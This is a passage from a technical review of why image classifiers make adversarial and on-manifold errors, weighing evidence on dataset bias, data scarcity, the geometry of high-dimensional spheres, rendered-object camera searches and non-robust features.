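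Qu and Xie generated pictures for 200,000 word pairs, each pairing an ImageNet class with another object, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the class. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must describe averages over groups of pictures, because a single answer is either right or wrong and a 14-point gap leaves most individual outcomes unexplained. The gap was still 13.4 points for the largest of four models, compared with 14.8 for the smallest.

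An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was then 10 points and the correlation was 0.75. This is the best available evidence that an unusual pairing lowers accuracy even when both objects are common, but it doesn't separate scarcity from spurious cues. A dustpan next to a broom may help the classifier guess "broom", so part of the gap could arise because familiar pairings make classification easier, not because unfamiliar ones make it harder.

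Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected photographs from two standard captioned collections, each showing a set of objects that never appeared together in CLIP's training data. CLIP had to place the right photograph for a caption among its top ten results, and it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When it had to find the caption for a photograph instead, it did slightly worse on new combinations.

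The average frequency of the individual objects predicted CLIP's success. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean, so a photograph with one object that appears 10,000 times in the training data and another that appears 100 times has an average of 1,000. They conclude that the rarest objects limit performance, and that CLIP can recombine objects that are common in its training data.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Finding a photograph among a few thousand can be easy if the model recognises the separate objects, whereas Qu and Xie asked the model to name one object while another competed with it. The retrieval study also defines "new" loosely. A photograph with four objects counts as new if those four never appeared together in training, even if every pair among them was common. The study counts an object only if the caption mentions it and an automatic tagger finds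 it, so some "new" combinations had probably occurred in training. In the caption-finding task, 89% to 98% of the photographs counted as new, which Wiedemer and colleagues attribute largely to background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

Retrieval also doesn't require a model to represent how the parts of a scene fit together. For example, a model can find a clip of someone peeling an onion by recognising the onion. *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) counts verbs, nouns and verb–noun pairs separately in the training data of video models. Greater exposure improved retrieval but not binding, the ability to connect the right action with the right object.

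Whether a rare combination causes errors probably also depends on how much its parts change each other's appearance. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), models handle unusual colours well because black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse. A phrase such as "before a game" is harder because the scene it describes looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Darkness and snow seem to fall between these cases. A bus keeps its shape at night, but its colour fades and its headlights dominate the picture. Snow also looks different under a street lamp than in sunlight. If so, training on images of snowy days and clear nights would partly help a model with snowy nights.

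Large, recent models can still have this problem. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Qwen3-VL 32B, a model that answers questions about pictures, was 47.4 percentage points less accurate when objects faced in unusual directions than in usual ones. For unusual spatial relations, the gap was 42.0 points. But as the paper points out, the usual and unusual directions have no correct answers in common, so the 47.4-point gap could arise because the unusual directions are rare or because the model tends to give the answer that usually goes with the object.

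Training data don't fully determine which combinations fail. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained 75 small language models on the same examples, changing only the random starting point. A measure computed from a model's own representations predicted its errors better than the same measure computed from another model's. The task used simple written commands, not images, so the result is only suggestive here. But the minivan results look similar: two classifiers trained on ImageNet differed by a factor of 25 on the same pictures.

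### Night and snow on the road

Driving datasets allow a more direct test of the standard examples, night and snow. If a network fails at night because it rarely saw night scenes in training, training it on night scenes should remove most of the errors. If night scenes are inherently harder, many of the errors should remain.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contains images of Swiss streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each matched with a clear-day picture of the same place. Networks assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or sky. The score for a class is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the area covered by either. The table gives the average score over all classes, in per cent, for networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear-day street scenes, and for networks trained on ACDC images of the same condition as the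 test.

| ACDC test images | DeepLabv3+, trained on Cityscapes | DeepLabv3+, trained on same condition | DeepLabv2, trained on Cityscapes | DeepLabv2, trained on same condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | not reported | not reported | 51.7 | 62.5 |
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 33.5 | 52.2 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 73.5 | 44.5 | 57.6 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 70.5 | 40.2 | 56.8 |
| Night | 25.0 | 59.2 | 30.1 | 45.4 |

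With only 400 training images from the matching condition, DeepLabv3+ improved by 34.2 points at night and 28.5 in snow. At first sight, this strongly supports the idea that on-manifold errors come from combinations that are rare in the training data.

But ACDC differs from Cityscapes in its camera and streets as well as its weather. In the clear-day row, DeepLabv2 gained 10.8 points from training on ACDC images, even though the weather and light were of the same kind as in Cityscapes. DeepLabv3+ shows a similar effect. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it only on ACDC's rainy daytime images, it scored 46.0 on ACDC's night images, compared with 25.0 after training on Cityscapes. Rainy days are darker than clear ones, which may explain some of that difference, but the shared camera and streets probably explain a good part of it.

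A better comparison is how far the score in each condition falls below the score on clear days. When trained on Cityscapes, DeepLabv2 scored 21.6 points lower at night than on clear days. When trained on the condition it was tested on, it still scored 17.1 points lower at night, so only about a fifth of the deficit disappeared. In snow, the deficit fell by about half, from 11.5 points to 5.7.

These shares are slightly too low, because the clear-day network had 800 ACDC training images and the others had 400. In the same study, DeepLabv2's overall score in bad conditions rose from 49.3 with 200 training images to 55.3 with 1,600, about two points per doubling. Adding two points to each condition's score raises the share that training removed to roughly 30% for night and two-thirds for snow. This rough estimate suggests that missing training data explain most of the trouble with snow but much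 less of the trouble with night.

Night pictures contain less information. Sakaridis and colleagues found that people couldn't label some regions from the picture alone, so the annotators also used the original video and the matching clear-day photograph. A second score in the study gives credit for flagging these regions as unreadable. When DeepLabv2 received the annotators' own map of these regions, its score rose from 45.4 to 54.7 at night but only from 56.8 to 58.4 in snow.

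An image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class is the most probable one given the image. If a dark patch is equally likely to be a wall or a hedge, a network that classifies it as a hedge hasn't made an avoidable mistake, even if the clear-day photograph shows a wall. Some errors at night are therefore not on-manifold adversarial examples, which are what the account tries to explain.

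Snow is difficult in itself because it covers the kerb and makes the road and pavement look alike. DeepLabv3+ had its lowest scores for both classes in snow, even after training on snowy images.

Other studies suggest that how much of the error comes from missing data, rather than from difficulty, depends on the task. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) compared networks trained on daytime signs, on night-time signs and on a mixture. All three network designs did badly at night after daytime training and recovered once their training included night images. The study used the mixture to show that the recovery didn't come only from having more images. However, the day and night images came from different datasets, so differences in camera and location may again explain part of the result.

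*ShadowWolf* (2025) tested wolf detectors on 806 daytime and 334 night-time camera-trap pictures, and they generally scored better at night. The camera's infrared lamp reaches only about 15 metres, so the animals visible at night are close and appear large, whereas daytime pictures also include distant wolves. The difficulty of night pictures therefore varies, and a high error rate at night isn't evidence of dataset bias without a comparison of networks trained with and without night pictures.

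None of these experiments tests the combination in the invented example. Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately recorded each adverse condition on its own, so ACDC contains snowy days and clear nights but no snowy nights. Researchers can use it to test what happens when one circumstance is missing from the training data, but not whether a combination is harder than its parts.

### When is a night failure a generalisation error?

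An error on a rare combination is a generalisation error if the source of the training images sometimes produces such scenes. If it never does, the error comes from distribution shift. Sakaridis and colleagues found 345 night scenes and 23 foggy ones among the 10,000 images in the pixel-labelled part of BDD100K, an American driving dataset. If a network trained on these images mislabels a new night scene from the same source, that is a generalisation error. When a network trained on Cityscapes fails on ACDC's night images, the cause is distribution shift, because Cityscapes was recorded in daylight and clear weather. According to its creators, ImageNet-A is also a case of distribution shift, because its images come from a distribution unlike ImageNet's.

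You can't always tell from the training set alone whether a failure is a generalisation error or the result of distribution shift. You also need to know how the images were collected. Suppose one in 10,000 minivan photographs from a given source shows an orange minivan in a snowy forest. A class with 1,280 training images from that source has a 12% chance of including at least one. The combination will probably be missing from the training set although it belongs to the distribution, so a failure on it is still a generalisation error. If the collectors had excluded winter pictures, the training set could look exactly the same, but the failure would be due to distribution shift.

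A change in how often circumstances occur can also turn many rare generalisation errors into a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the classifier from the invented example moves to a northern town in winter, where snowy nights make up 40% of images and the other three circumstances 20% each. Its error rate rises from 2.9% to 21.4%, although it is no worse in any single circumstance. The same kinds of mistake could have occurred under the original distribution, but distribution shift causes all of the rise in the error rate.

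## Do on-manifold errors remain when the training data are balanced?

On-manifold errors remain even when no region of the training data is rarer than any other. One study showed this with points on spheres and another with computer-drawn objects. Both drew their training and test data from exactly the same distribution, so dataset bias can't be the cause. But balanced data can still be sparse, and the errors seem to depend heavily on the number of training examples relative to the variety of inputs.

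### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced images with points in a 500-dimensional space. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The two classes are equally common, and every point on a given sphere is equally likely. The manifold is therefore known exactly, and the label is never ambiguous because it depends only on the distance from the centre.

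A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points that were each used once, classified 20 million new points without an error. At 95% confidence, this rules out an error rate above about 1.5 in 10 million.

Next they searched for errors with projected gradient descent, but changed the projection so that it rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre after each step. This kept the point on its own sphere, so its true label stayed the same and the search needed no image generator or human judge.

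The search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The average distance to the nearest error may be smaller, because the search doesn't always find the nearest one.

Two-dimensional slices through the space show why random testing missed these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to an ideal circle halfway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions the search had found, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such slices take up almost none of the space, so a random point is almost never near one.

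These errors are in the support of the distribution, so they are generalisation errors, even though none appeared among 20 million test points. Neither of the ways dataset bias can cause errors applies here, because no part of either sphere is under-represented and no single coordinate is a spurious cue. Each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative in both classes.

### How far away can the nearest error be?

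Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this task. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is then at most about:

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹(p), gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For an accuracy of 99%, it is 2.33. Dividing this by the square root of 500, which is 22.4, shows that the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.10 for a classifier with 1% error.

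The table gives the limit in 500 dimensions for several error rates.

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

The allowed distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Doubling the distance allowed at a 1% error rate would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower.

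This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap with 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface extends to within 6 degrees of the equator. About 95% of the surface lies within 5 degrees of the equator, so most points are close to the cap. A mathematical result from 1977 shows that if the same errors formed any other shape, they would on average be at least as close.

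Gilmer and colleagues also measured how close real networks come to this limit. They trained 60 networks, using three designs and five training-set sizes, and checked them at several stages of training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the greatest possible, both for a simple network and for an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters.

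On the spheres, the stronger claim by Stutz and colleagues, that on-manifold robustness is "nothing different than generalization", is nearly right. The error rate limits the distance to the nearest error, and trained networks come close to that limit. But this depends on the shape of the sphere and on how networks learn this task, so it may not carry over to other data.

### Wrong coefficients that cancel

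A simpler network shows how a classifier can be wrong in most directions and still almost never make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call it the quadratic network because it squares its internal values. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

On the inner sphere, the squares add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients α. On the outer sphere, they add up to 1.69. The network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. If one coefficient is 1.2, the network misclassifies the point on the inner sphere that lies along the corresponding axis.

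When trained on 50 million points, the network got all 500 coefficients right and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper gives two versions of this result, one with 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and the other with 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

Suppose, for example, that half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the errors cancel and the weighted average is about 0.8, which is below 1. The average exceeds 1 only if the first group holds more than 75% of the squared length, which happens about once in 10¹⁷ random draws. But an attacker can move a typical point into this region by rotating it 15 degrees,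 a distance of 0.26.

Training doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues started one network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and it is barely affected by the network's behaviour in a direction that almost no training point lies along.

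This example also shows that data can have rare regions even when they are distributed uniformly over a sphere. A point with 75% of its squared length in one half of the coordinates is extraordinarily rare. The value of each coordinate may be common, but some combinations of 500 values almost never occur. The spheres therefore rule out bias, meaning a mismatch between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on, but they don't rule out scarcity.

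### Do photographs behave like spheres?

The sphere theorem is an example of concentration of measure. In a concentrated distribution, almost every point lies close to any set that has a substantial share of the probability. If photographs were concentrated in this way, a classifier with even a small test error would have errors close to most images, however carefully the training data had been balanced.

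Gilmer and colleagues found that an ordinary network's errors on MNIST were much closer to the images than its error rate required. For comparison, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors by drawing a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the images fell beyond it. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. The ordinary network had 0.7% error, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. They also cite the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, which had 1.4% error but an estimated distance of 5.0.

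The same construction in a direction where digits hardly vary gave a set containing 0.01% of the images at an average distance of 0.084. This set is a hundred times smaller than the other imaginary set but nearly 80 times closer. The size of an error set is a good guide to how near it can be on a sphere, which extends equally in every direction, but a poor one on MNIST, which varies far more in some directions than in others. These distances also take in pixel grids that no one would write, so the nearest error on the manifold may be further away.

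Other theorems replace the spheres with different assumptions, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are concentrated enough. Fawzi and colleagues proved a related result for images that a smooth generator produces from normally distributed latent codes. A smooth generator turns small changes in the code into small changes in the image.

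The geometry behind the result for generators resembles that of the sphere. If a classifier divides the latent codes into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of codes lie within a distance of 2 from a code in the other class, however many numbers each code contains. That distance is relatively small for codes of 500 numbers, which have a typical length of about 22, but large for the ten-number codes that Stutz and colleagues used, which have a typical length of about 3.

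But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. If the true classes also divide the codes in half, most codes lie just as close to the true boundary, where the correct answer changes too. A result about errors has to start from the set of misclassified codes. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the codes, the average distance from a code to the nearest misclassified code is at most about 2.33. This is the same result as the sphere theorem, with the same dependence on the error rate.

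Shafahi and colleagues proved another version, for images spread over a cube in which each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. An image of that class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an image that gets a different answer, with probability at least:

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. For pure static, where U is 1, the probability at a distance of 1 is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is very small, since two random colour images of 32 × 32 pixels are about 23 apart. But if real images are packed into a small part of the cube, U is very large and the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative.

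Earlier studies used MNIST and CIFAR-10, at a single low resolution, to estimate how concentrated real images are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead used photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures, and shrank the images in each collection to several sizes. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box they could fit around the images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary. For seed pictures of 96 × 96 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about 10 to the power of −35,000. With boxes that small, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no useful limit.

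The classes seemed to become more tightly packed as resolution increased, but part of this trend may be an artefact. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 pixel values, and the method requires more images than that for each class, so the researchers made 30,000 or more by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. A sample only slightly larger than the number of dimensions makes the box look too thin in many directions.

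A tiny volume doesn't rule out the sphere effect either. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres are infinitely thin, so they have no volume, yet any classifier with 1% error on them has errors close to most points. Tight packing does allow a perfect classifier, and one exists for the spheres. But whether an imperfect classifier is vulnerable depends on how the data are spread along the manifold, which the box doesn't measure.

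The dimension of the manifold is probably more informative. Estimates for ImageNet range from 26 to 43, far below 500. For a classifier with 1% error on a sphere in 44 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error could be about 0.35, more than three times as far as in 500 dimensions. If the manifold of photographs behaved like such a sphere, the theorem would allow errors to be much farther from photographs on average.

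Resolution still matters in practice, at least for pixel attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool a network on 90% of seed pictures. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, this change fell by more than four-fifths between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total distance rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixel values. The researchers leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

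### Half a million rendered objects

The rendered-object study is closer to ordinary image recognition. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about 500,000 pictures of objects from a library of 3D models, 1,000 per object. For each picture, a program chose the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges. The camera could be near or far and view the object from any side, including upside down. One to four lights of random colour, size and position lit the scene.

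This design removes the usual sources of dataset bias. Every object appears equally often, and its class is unrelated to viewpoint or lighting. All objects have the same surface material, so a network can't use texture as a spurious cue. The same program, with the same settings, generates the training and test images.

To look for errors, Madan and colleagues started from a correctly classified picture and searched over the ten numbers that describe the camera. Their method, CMA-Search, doesn't use gradients:

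1. Generate several slightly different camera settings around the current one.
2. Render a picture for each and run the classifier on it.
3. Rank the settings by how little probability the classifier gives to the correct class.
4. Shift the next round of settings towards the most harmful ones.
5. Stop at the first error or after 15 rounds.

For ResNet18, a small standard network, the search found an error for 71% of correctly classified pictures by changing the camera position by only 1.83% on average. For ViT, which has a different design called a transformer, it succeeded for about 85% of pictures. When the search changed the lights instead of the camera, it found errors for 42% of pictures with ResNet18, with an average change of 6.52%. Because rendering is slow, each rate comes from ten runs of only 20 starting pictures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

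The search method affects whether errors are found. Gradient-based searches struggled to find errors in these scenes, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the small number of parameters. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether errors exist near a point on the manifold from whether a particular attack can reach them. Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, but they acknowledge that errors may still have existed.

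Madan and colleagues also compared the camera and light settings of correctly and incorrectly classified pictures. For several object classes and network designs, the errors were spread across the whole range with no clear pattern. If the errors came from a few neglected viewpoints, they would probably cluster there. But this kind of comparison can miss patterns that involve several settings at once. For example, Metzen and colleagues' orange minivan caused no trouble when they changed one attribute at a time.

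The same approach is harder to apply to photographs, because a photograph's viewpoint is fixed. Madan and colleagues used a model that generates new views from a single photograph, and found errors close to ImageNet pictures for both ResNet18 and CLIP. They acknowledge that the generated views may lie outside the distribution.

### Does the result count against dataset bias?

The paper's answer to this question changed between versions. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* presents the result mainly as evidence for the theory that most points in a high-dimensional space lie close to a true class boundary, so a slightly misplaced learned boundary puts errors near almost every point. In the journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead open by challenging dataset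 bias as an explanation. They note in the abstract that earlier work blamed such failures on images outside the training distribution, and offer failures inside it as counter-evidence. They also extend the findings to Co3D, a collection of real objects filmed from many angles.

The later framing fits the experiment better. Moving a camera around a chair never turns the chair into a table, so there is no true class boundary for the search over camera settings to approach. The paper doesn't show that the errors on rendered objects lie near ambiguous pictures, and the absence of a pattern across viewpoints doesn't support that idea. Some errors may still occur near angles from which two objects look alike.

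A network can fail on many realistic images even when its training data represent every viewpoint and lighting condition fairly, so dataset bias doesn't explain all on-manifold errors. Bias may still be a common cause, because an experiment with unbiased data can't measure how many errors bias adds in other datasets.

The models' low accuracy also makes the 71% figure less surprising. ResNet18 was 75% accurate on new pictures of the objects in its training set and 70% accurate on new objects. ViT was 58% accurate on the familiar objects. With an error rate of 25%, five random pictures would include at least one error 76% of the time. Neighbouring pictures aren't independent, so errors are harder to find by searching nearby than by drawing five pictures at random, but the search also involves many more attempts and targets the settings where the model is weakest.

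The search also shows where the errors are. They seem to be scattered finely among the correct answers, so a small camera movement is usually enough to reach one.

The search fooled less accurate networks on more pictures. In a separate set of measurements from the same study, light changes fooled ResNet18 on 33% of pictures instead of 42%. The four convolutional networks in that set were 75% to 82% accurate and failed on 20% to 33% of pictures, while the three transformers were 58% to 64% accurate and failed on 41% to 54%. Seven networks are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the pattern is what one would expect if on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors.

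Some of the failures may be unavoidable, as with unreadable night scenes. A camera placed very close to an object may capture only a flat surface, and a badly placed light can leave most of the object dark. Such cases are probably a minority of the errors, since each search starts from a correctly classified picture and usually makes a small change. A check with human viewers would give a better estimate.

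### Balanced data can still be sparse

The camera has ten settings, and each light has eleven: three for its position, three for its direction, two for its size and three for its colour. Even a scene with a single light has 21 settings. Dividing each setting into just a low half and a high half would give about 2.1 million combinations. The training set has 1,000 pictures per object, so it covers less than 0.05% of these combinations for each one.

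Nearly every combination of object, viewpoint and lighting is missing from the training data. The experiment made all combinations equally rare, so a network still has to generalise across large gaps everywhere, although it can partly compensate by learning from other objects in similar views.

The result's implications for the account's second claim therefore depend on what "rarity" means. The experiment shows that errors occur even when no combination is rarer than the others, but it is consistent with rarity as a cause if the word means only that the training set has few or no examples of a combination. Defenders of the account could fairly adopt that second meaning, but they would have to give up the part of the claim about dataset bias, because more careful collection can't fix a shortage that affects every combination equally.

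### How much balanced data would be enough?

Madan and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of training data in a simpler setting, where they could vary it widely. They drew points from two uniform distributions that don't overlap and trained networks to classify which distribution each point came from. Even a decision tree, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time, can solve this task. The networks were more than 99% accurate in nearly all cases.

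CMA-Search still found an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training set reached a critical size. Beyond that size, some networks became robust. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the required number of points almost a hundredfold. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million points weren't enough. As the training set grew, the errors were found further from the starting points.

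This is good evidence that a shortage of data can cause errors even when the data are balanced. It agrees with the results for the quadratic network, where most of the coefficients were wrong after training on a million points and none were wrong after 50 million.

In the slices that Madan and colleagues plotted, the errors lay in a continuous band next to the edge of the class, with no isolated spots elsewhere. They take this as support for the boundary theory, and the theory does fit this experiment. The training set contains few points right at the edge of a class, which gives the network little information about where the edge is. Kindermans and Staats likewise found that on-manifold errors in their curve-crossing task lay closer to the true boundary than typical images did.

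Madan and colleagues then tried to remove the errors by retraining. In the 100-dimensional version, they added 20,000 of the adversarial examples they had found to 100,000 ordinary training points. The search for adversarial examples still succeeded every time. They explain that the added points came from the same distribution as the rest, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger.

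That explanation is plausible, but the test was also small. Some networks became robust with 100,000 points in 20 dimensions. If 100 dimensions require almost a hundred times as many, the threshold would be around 10 million points, and the retrained network had 120,000. The test used only the uniform data, so it doesn't show whether retraining would help with the rendered objects.

Near the critical size, robustness varied greatly between networks trained in the same way. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and changed one source of randomness at a time. The table shows how often the search succeeded in each case.

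| What they varied | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Randomness in the search itself | 14% |
| Randomness in the training procedure | 22% |
| The sample of training points | 8% |
| The network's initial weights | 99% |

Replacing the training points barely changed the network's robustness, but replacing the initial weights removed nearly all of it. The original network had therefore started from unusually favourable weights, and most other starting weights led to a network with errors close by. Madan and colleagues tested only one robust network this way, so the exact rates may not be typical. Still, if chance gaps in a particular training set had caused the errors, replacing that set should have changed the result more than replacing the initial weights.

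## Does the account explain failures under tiny pixel changes?

On-manifold generalisation errors and missing scenes explain few of the failures under tiny pixel changes. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a bus doesn't make the scene rare, and it usually moves the image off the manifold, where low test error on clean images doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, two of which keep part of this account in a changed form. One traces the failures to patterns in the dataset, and the other traces them to test errors on a wider range of images.

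### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that pixel attacks work because classifiers rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every image in the most harmful way the cap allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust, like the average of the weak features in the toy model by Tsipras and colleagues. Ordinary training does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

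Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real datasets:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the target class.
4. Relabel the image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
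5. Train a new network on these relabelled images and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so a network that used only the object would do no better than guessing, or 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, each kind of object always gets the same wrong label, so such a network would misclassify almost every clean image.

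The table shows accuracy on clean test images. It includes a replication from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026).

| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Reduced ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
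| Relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The perturbations must therefore contain information that also helps classify clean images. With random targets, a little visible information about the target class may leak into the pictures, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes only a small amount of accuracy to this leak. The leak is even less likely to explain the accuracy under the fixed rule, where the visible object steers the classifier away from the correct answer.

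Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the idea that non-robust features are as fundamental as visible ones, but they can still explain why classifiers trained on labels are vulnerable.

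These patterns are dataset bias in a loose sense, because they predict the label but the people who chose the labels never noticed them. In the stricter sense used so far, bias is a mismatch between the dataset and the world. The relabelling experiment can't reveal such a mismatch because its test images come from the same source as its training images. Some of the patterns may be traces of cameras or image compression, which would not predict the label in images from other sources. Others may be real properties of fur or metal that hold everywhere. Collecting more varied scenes might remove the first kind, but the second would still predict the label.

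Under this explanation, non-robust features help the network classify clean images, so the network is vulnerable partly because it generalises well. The attack combines visible content with a faint pattern that almost never accompanies it in real images.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Not every pixel attack uses such features. Crawford and colleagues built perturbations that fooled one network without changing the answers of four others that differed from it only in their starting weights. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about what guessing would give.

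These perturbations, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, are also easy to disrupt. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, only 3.9% of the altered images still got the target label, and 85.7% got their original label back. With an ordinary attack, 95.1% kept the target label.

To find out how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack moved the combined output of the four other networks. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between clean images of the two classes. With ε at 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual cap of 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to matter mainly for the smallest attacks.

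Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, but the size of perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed the same.

Non-robust features are harder to remove from the data than to find. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In the replication, that classifier had 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At ε = 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the classifier at 8/255 again used non-robust features,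 so it had apparently learned such features from the supposedly robust images.

### Directions that training leaves open

Other explanations are geometric. Training images lie close to a thin sheet in pixel space, so the training loss hardly depends on what a network does away from that sheet. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes how this could leave the boundary between two classes very close to every image. Early in training, the boundary settles along the sheet. It then develops shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving an image slightly off the sheet.

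The model suggests another interpretation of the relabelling experiment. If the sheet is at height 0, the network's boundary might be at −1 under the cats and +1 over the bowls of guacamole, with everything above the boundary classified as "cat". An attack moves the cats down to −2 and the guacamole up to +2. The researchers then train a new network to call the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamole "cat". If the new network draws its boundary halfway between these images and the sheet, at −1 and +1 again, it will classify the clean images at height 0 correctly.

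The two readings rest on different assumptions about clean images. A non-robust feature varies between clean images and helps to classify them, whereas all clean images have the same value along a direction exactly perpendicular to the sheet, so that direction carries no information about their class. Real images probably vary slightly in almost every direction, so the distinction is less sharp in practice.

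The evidence that training creates an unusual weakness off the manifold is mixed. In the dimpled-manifold paper, attacks confined to an estimated manifold had to move CIFAR-10 images about six times as far as unrestricted attacks did. But the estimated manifold had only 128 dimensions, compared with 3,072 in pixel space. The ratio would be about √(3,072/128), or 4.9, even if the classifier's most sensitive direction were random. The same calculation gives 7 for MNIST and 6.5 for ImageNet, where the measured ratios were 3.6 and 5.7. So the difference in distance mostly reflects how many directions lead off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized noise is better evidence of extra sensitivity off the manifold.

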